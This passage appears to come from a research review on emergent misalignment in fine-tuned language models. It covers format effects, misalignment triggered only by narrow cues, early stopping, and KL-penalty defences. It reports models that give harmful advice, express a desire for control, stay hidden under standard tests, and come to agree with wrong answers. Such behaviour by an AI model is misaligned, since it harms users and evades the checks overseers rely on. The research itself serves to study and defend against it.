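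In experiments by Li, Dai and colleagues, changing only the format of the training examples also lowered broad misalignment, by 52.5% on average. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into a Python function that returns the same advice. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on code tend to answer other questions with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned.

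The same researchers tested whether different fine-tuned models share one direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's direction from that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consisted of advice, so finding shared heads across them doesn't establish whether the mechanism is the same for code.

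Finally, Li, Dai and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The instruction produced no consistent link with distance. The average correlation across four models was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning, but the instructed models varied widely. One had a correlation of +0.69, and another had −0.66, almost the same as that model's correlation after fine-tuning.

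The two explanations could both be true, because features can describe what changes inside the model while distance describes which prompts bring out the change. For example, a malicious character could become active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the question open because each account rests on different models and datasets. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets under the same conditions and scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways, so a single evil character seems too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

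The effect of format is perhaps the most important finding for learned values. The harmful lesson spread far beyond the training examples, but their format, a surface feature, still influenced where it appeared. Where a good value appears could also depend on surface features of its training examples, even if the value spreads widely.

### Harm that waits for a cue

Adding harmless examples can limit how far harmful behavior spreads by teaching the model where that behavior doesn't belong. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers on standard test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

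They found a larger effect with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string. Code-related prompts could also bring out misalignment when training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations came after the insecure code instead of alongside it. Even after training on the educational control, GPT-4.1 misbehaved when the test prompts included statements about educational purposes similar to those in the training data.

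Memorization doesn't explain these results, because fishing trips and questions about making money were not in the training data. The models had learned a broad behavior that appeared only under a narrow condition. Good behavior could be limited in the same way when nearly all the safety examples are conversations without tools, as they were for the Claude 4 models.

A surface cue can also distort measurements of how easily misalignment goes away. Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a similarly rapid reversal when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples and did not return when the risky advice resumed. But the safe answers were much longer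 than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The model had apparently tied part of what it learned to answer length. The experiment covered one model and eight test questions, so it doesn't show that length explains other reports of rapid realignment.

### Stopping before the harm spreads

If a model learns the broad lesson later than the narrow one, stopping training early could preserve the narrow lesson and avoid the broad one. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving models every few steps during training on insecure code and finding the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. On average, that version had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping in time preserved at least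 90% of the task performance.

This resembles grokking in that a broader pattern appears late. But the models could already write insecure code for new requests when the misalignment appeared, so they were moving from a narrow rule to a broader one rather than from stored examples to a rule.

Early stopping failed on reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after only 38.6% of the task learning, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. Medical advice is closer to test questions about harm than code is, so this failure fits Li, Dai and colleagues' findings about distance. It also means early stopping works best when the unwanted behavior is least related to the wanted one.

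Larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Among 13 models trained on code, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, the correlation between size and severity of misalignment was 0.67. Among 12 models trained on medical advice, it was 0.90. Larger models have more room to store their training examples, but they still generalized the harm. Small models can be affected too, since other researchers have induced emergent misalignment in one with only half a billion parameters.

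Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether a different course of training could lead to a narrower solution that fits the data equally well. They varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of updates at each point in training. Some schedules lowered the update size smoothly, some restarted it at intervals, and others cycled it up and down. The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reports 29 schedules for one Qwen model and one dataset of risky financial advice. They found no run with equal or lower training loss and meaningfully better broad alignment.

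Runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned. To look for exceptions, the researchers found the pair of runs in which the lower-loss run was more aligned by the largest margin. That margin was as high as 19 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but it shrank to less than five with 200 or more, so most of it was noise. If the models had lowered their loss mainly by memorizing individual responses, fitting the training data more closely should not have made their answers to unrelated questions worse.

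However, all the runs used LoRA, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions. A narrow solution might exist that none of the runs reached. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found broad misalignment to be a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and to require smaller parameter changes, which suggests why a narrow solution would be hard to reach.

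### Penalizing changes in behavior

A more direct approach is to penalize the spread itself. Kaczér and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss for the model in training, θ. The second measures how far its predictions are from those of the original model, θ₀, which the method assumes is aligned. The factor λ, here 0.1, sets the strength of this penalty. Training can still change the model's predictions, but only where doing so reduces the first term by more than it increases the penalty.

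They compared this with mixing in 5% of harmless examples that would be especially hard for a misaligned model. To find these, they calculated

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

for each candidate, where the L's are the losses of misaligned and aligned models on its answer and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. The method picks examples with a high s and leaves out refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one run per result.

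| Harmful training data | Other subjects: no defense | Other subjects: KL penalty | Other subjects: selected examples | Same subject: no defense | Same subject: KL penalty | Same subject: selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

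A high score in the last three columns means that the model learned what the data taught. This learning stands in for a skill a developer wants to keep. The KL penalty reduced the spread by about 90%, but it also reduced learning in every subject. Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training data, so it opposed the changes needed to learn from the examples.

The KL penalty was most harmful when the task contradicted what the model already knew. In one test, the arithmetic operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while training with the penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm, however, on questions in Faroese.

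Another regularizer penalized changes in the model's internal activations instead of its predictions. At the strength the researchers chose, it barely affected the spread, which stayed between 3.6% and 26.8% for the four subjects. Penalizing internal features associated with misalignment seems to work better, at least briefly. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), this worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

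The model trained on the selected examples learned the harmful task fully and hardly misbehaved elsewhere, which seems to solve the problem in the table. But the tests used standard questions, which Dubiński and colleagues' models also passed after training on mixed data, so the model could still show misalignment in response to the right cue.

### Keeping a skill and blocking its side effects

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues calculated the KL penalty on separate examples of good behavior. This leaves the model free to change on the task and penalizes changes elsewhere. They compared seven methods that could all use a small set of alignment examples, less than a quarter the size of the training data.

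In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on harmful medical advice, with the aim of having it give bad advice only on medical questions. About 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers were also available. Mixing these in without extra weight slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave some of the best combinations of task learning and alignment, but no method avoided the trade-off between them.

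Memorization probably caused problems here. Azarbal and colleagues describe the model as overfitting to the added examples, so it behaved well on those without staying aligned in general. A KL penalty gives the model less to memorize, because the original model already satisfies the penalty perfectly and the penalty covers the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one in the example. But overfitting alone doesn't explain why the added examples made general alignment slightly worse. A more varied set of safety examples worked better.

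The second experiment is closer to ordinary training, since nothing in the data was harmful. A small Gemma model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the model could respond correctly to these requests just by agreeing. The model got better at finding divisors and at related arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, including on medicine and capital cities.

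As a remedy, the researchers used alignment examples in which the assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising. So did gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that would affect the model's performance on them. Results varied a lot between the six runs of each method, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The protection was also weaker for subjects less related to the examples.

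A toy experiment shows how a small number of examples can fail to restore a rule. Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to assign colors to points according to a rule that depended on an accompanying word. They then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category mostly fixed the answers for that word alone. When the examples used five words from the category, the model also improved on other words in that category, and in some cases on other categories. Variety also helped models generalize in several experiments on fine-tuning.

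### What the penalty favors

A regularizer can narrow or widen what a model learns, depending on what it penalizes. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts keeps a model's behavior there close to the original, which helps when the new data is harmful and the original model is aligned. But the same penalty would also limit how far a good value generalizes. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in health conversations, the model became less likely to cheat at programming. A strong KL penalty on programming prompts would have worked against that improvement.

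Weight decay could have the opposite effect, because it favors solutions with small parameters. If it pulls a model toward its original parameters, and broad misalignment requires a smaller change than narrow misalignment, stronger weight decay should make the misalignment generalize more broadly. The same preference might help a good value generalize, if the broad version also requires a smaller change than the narrow one.

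Neither penalty distinguishes good values from bad ones. With a KL penalty, the developer makes that distinction by choosing the original model and the prompts on which to preserve its behavior. During later training, the penalty can protect values that the original model already has, but it cannot teach new ones.
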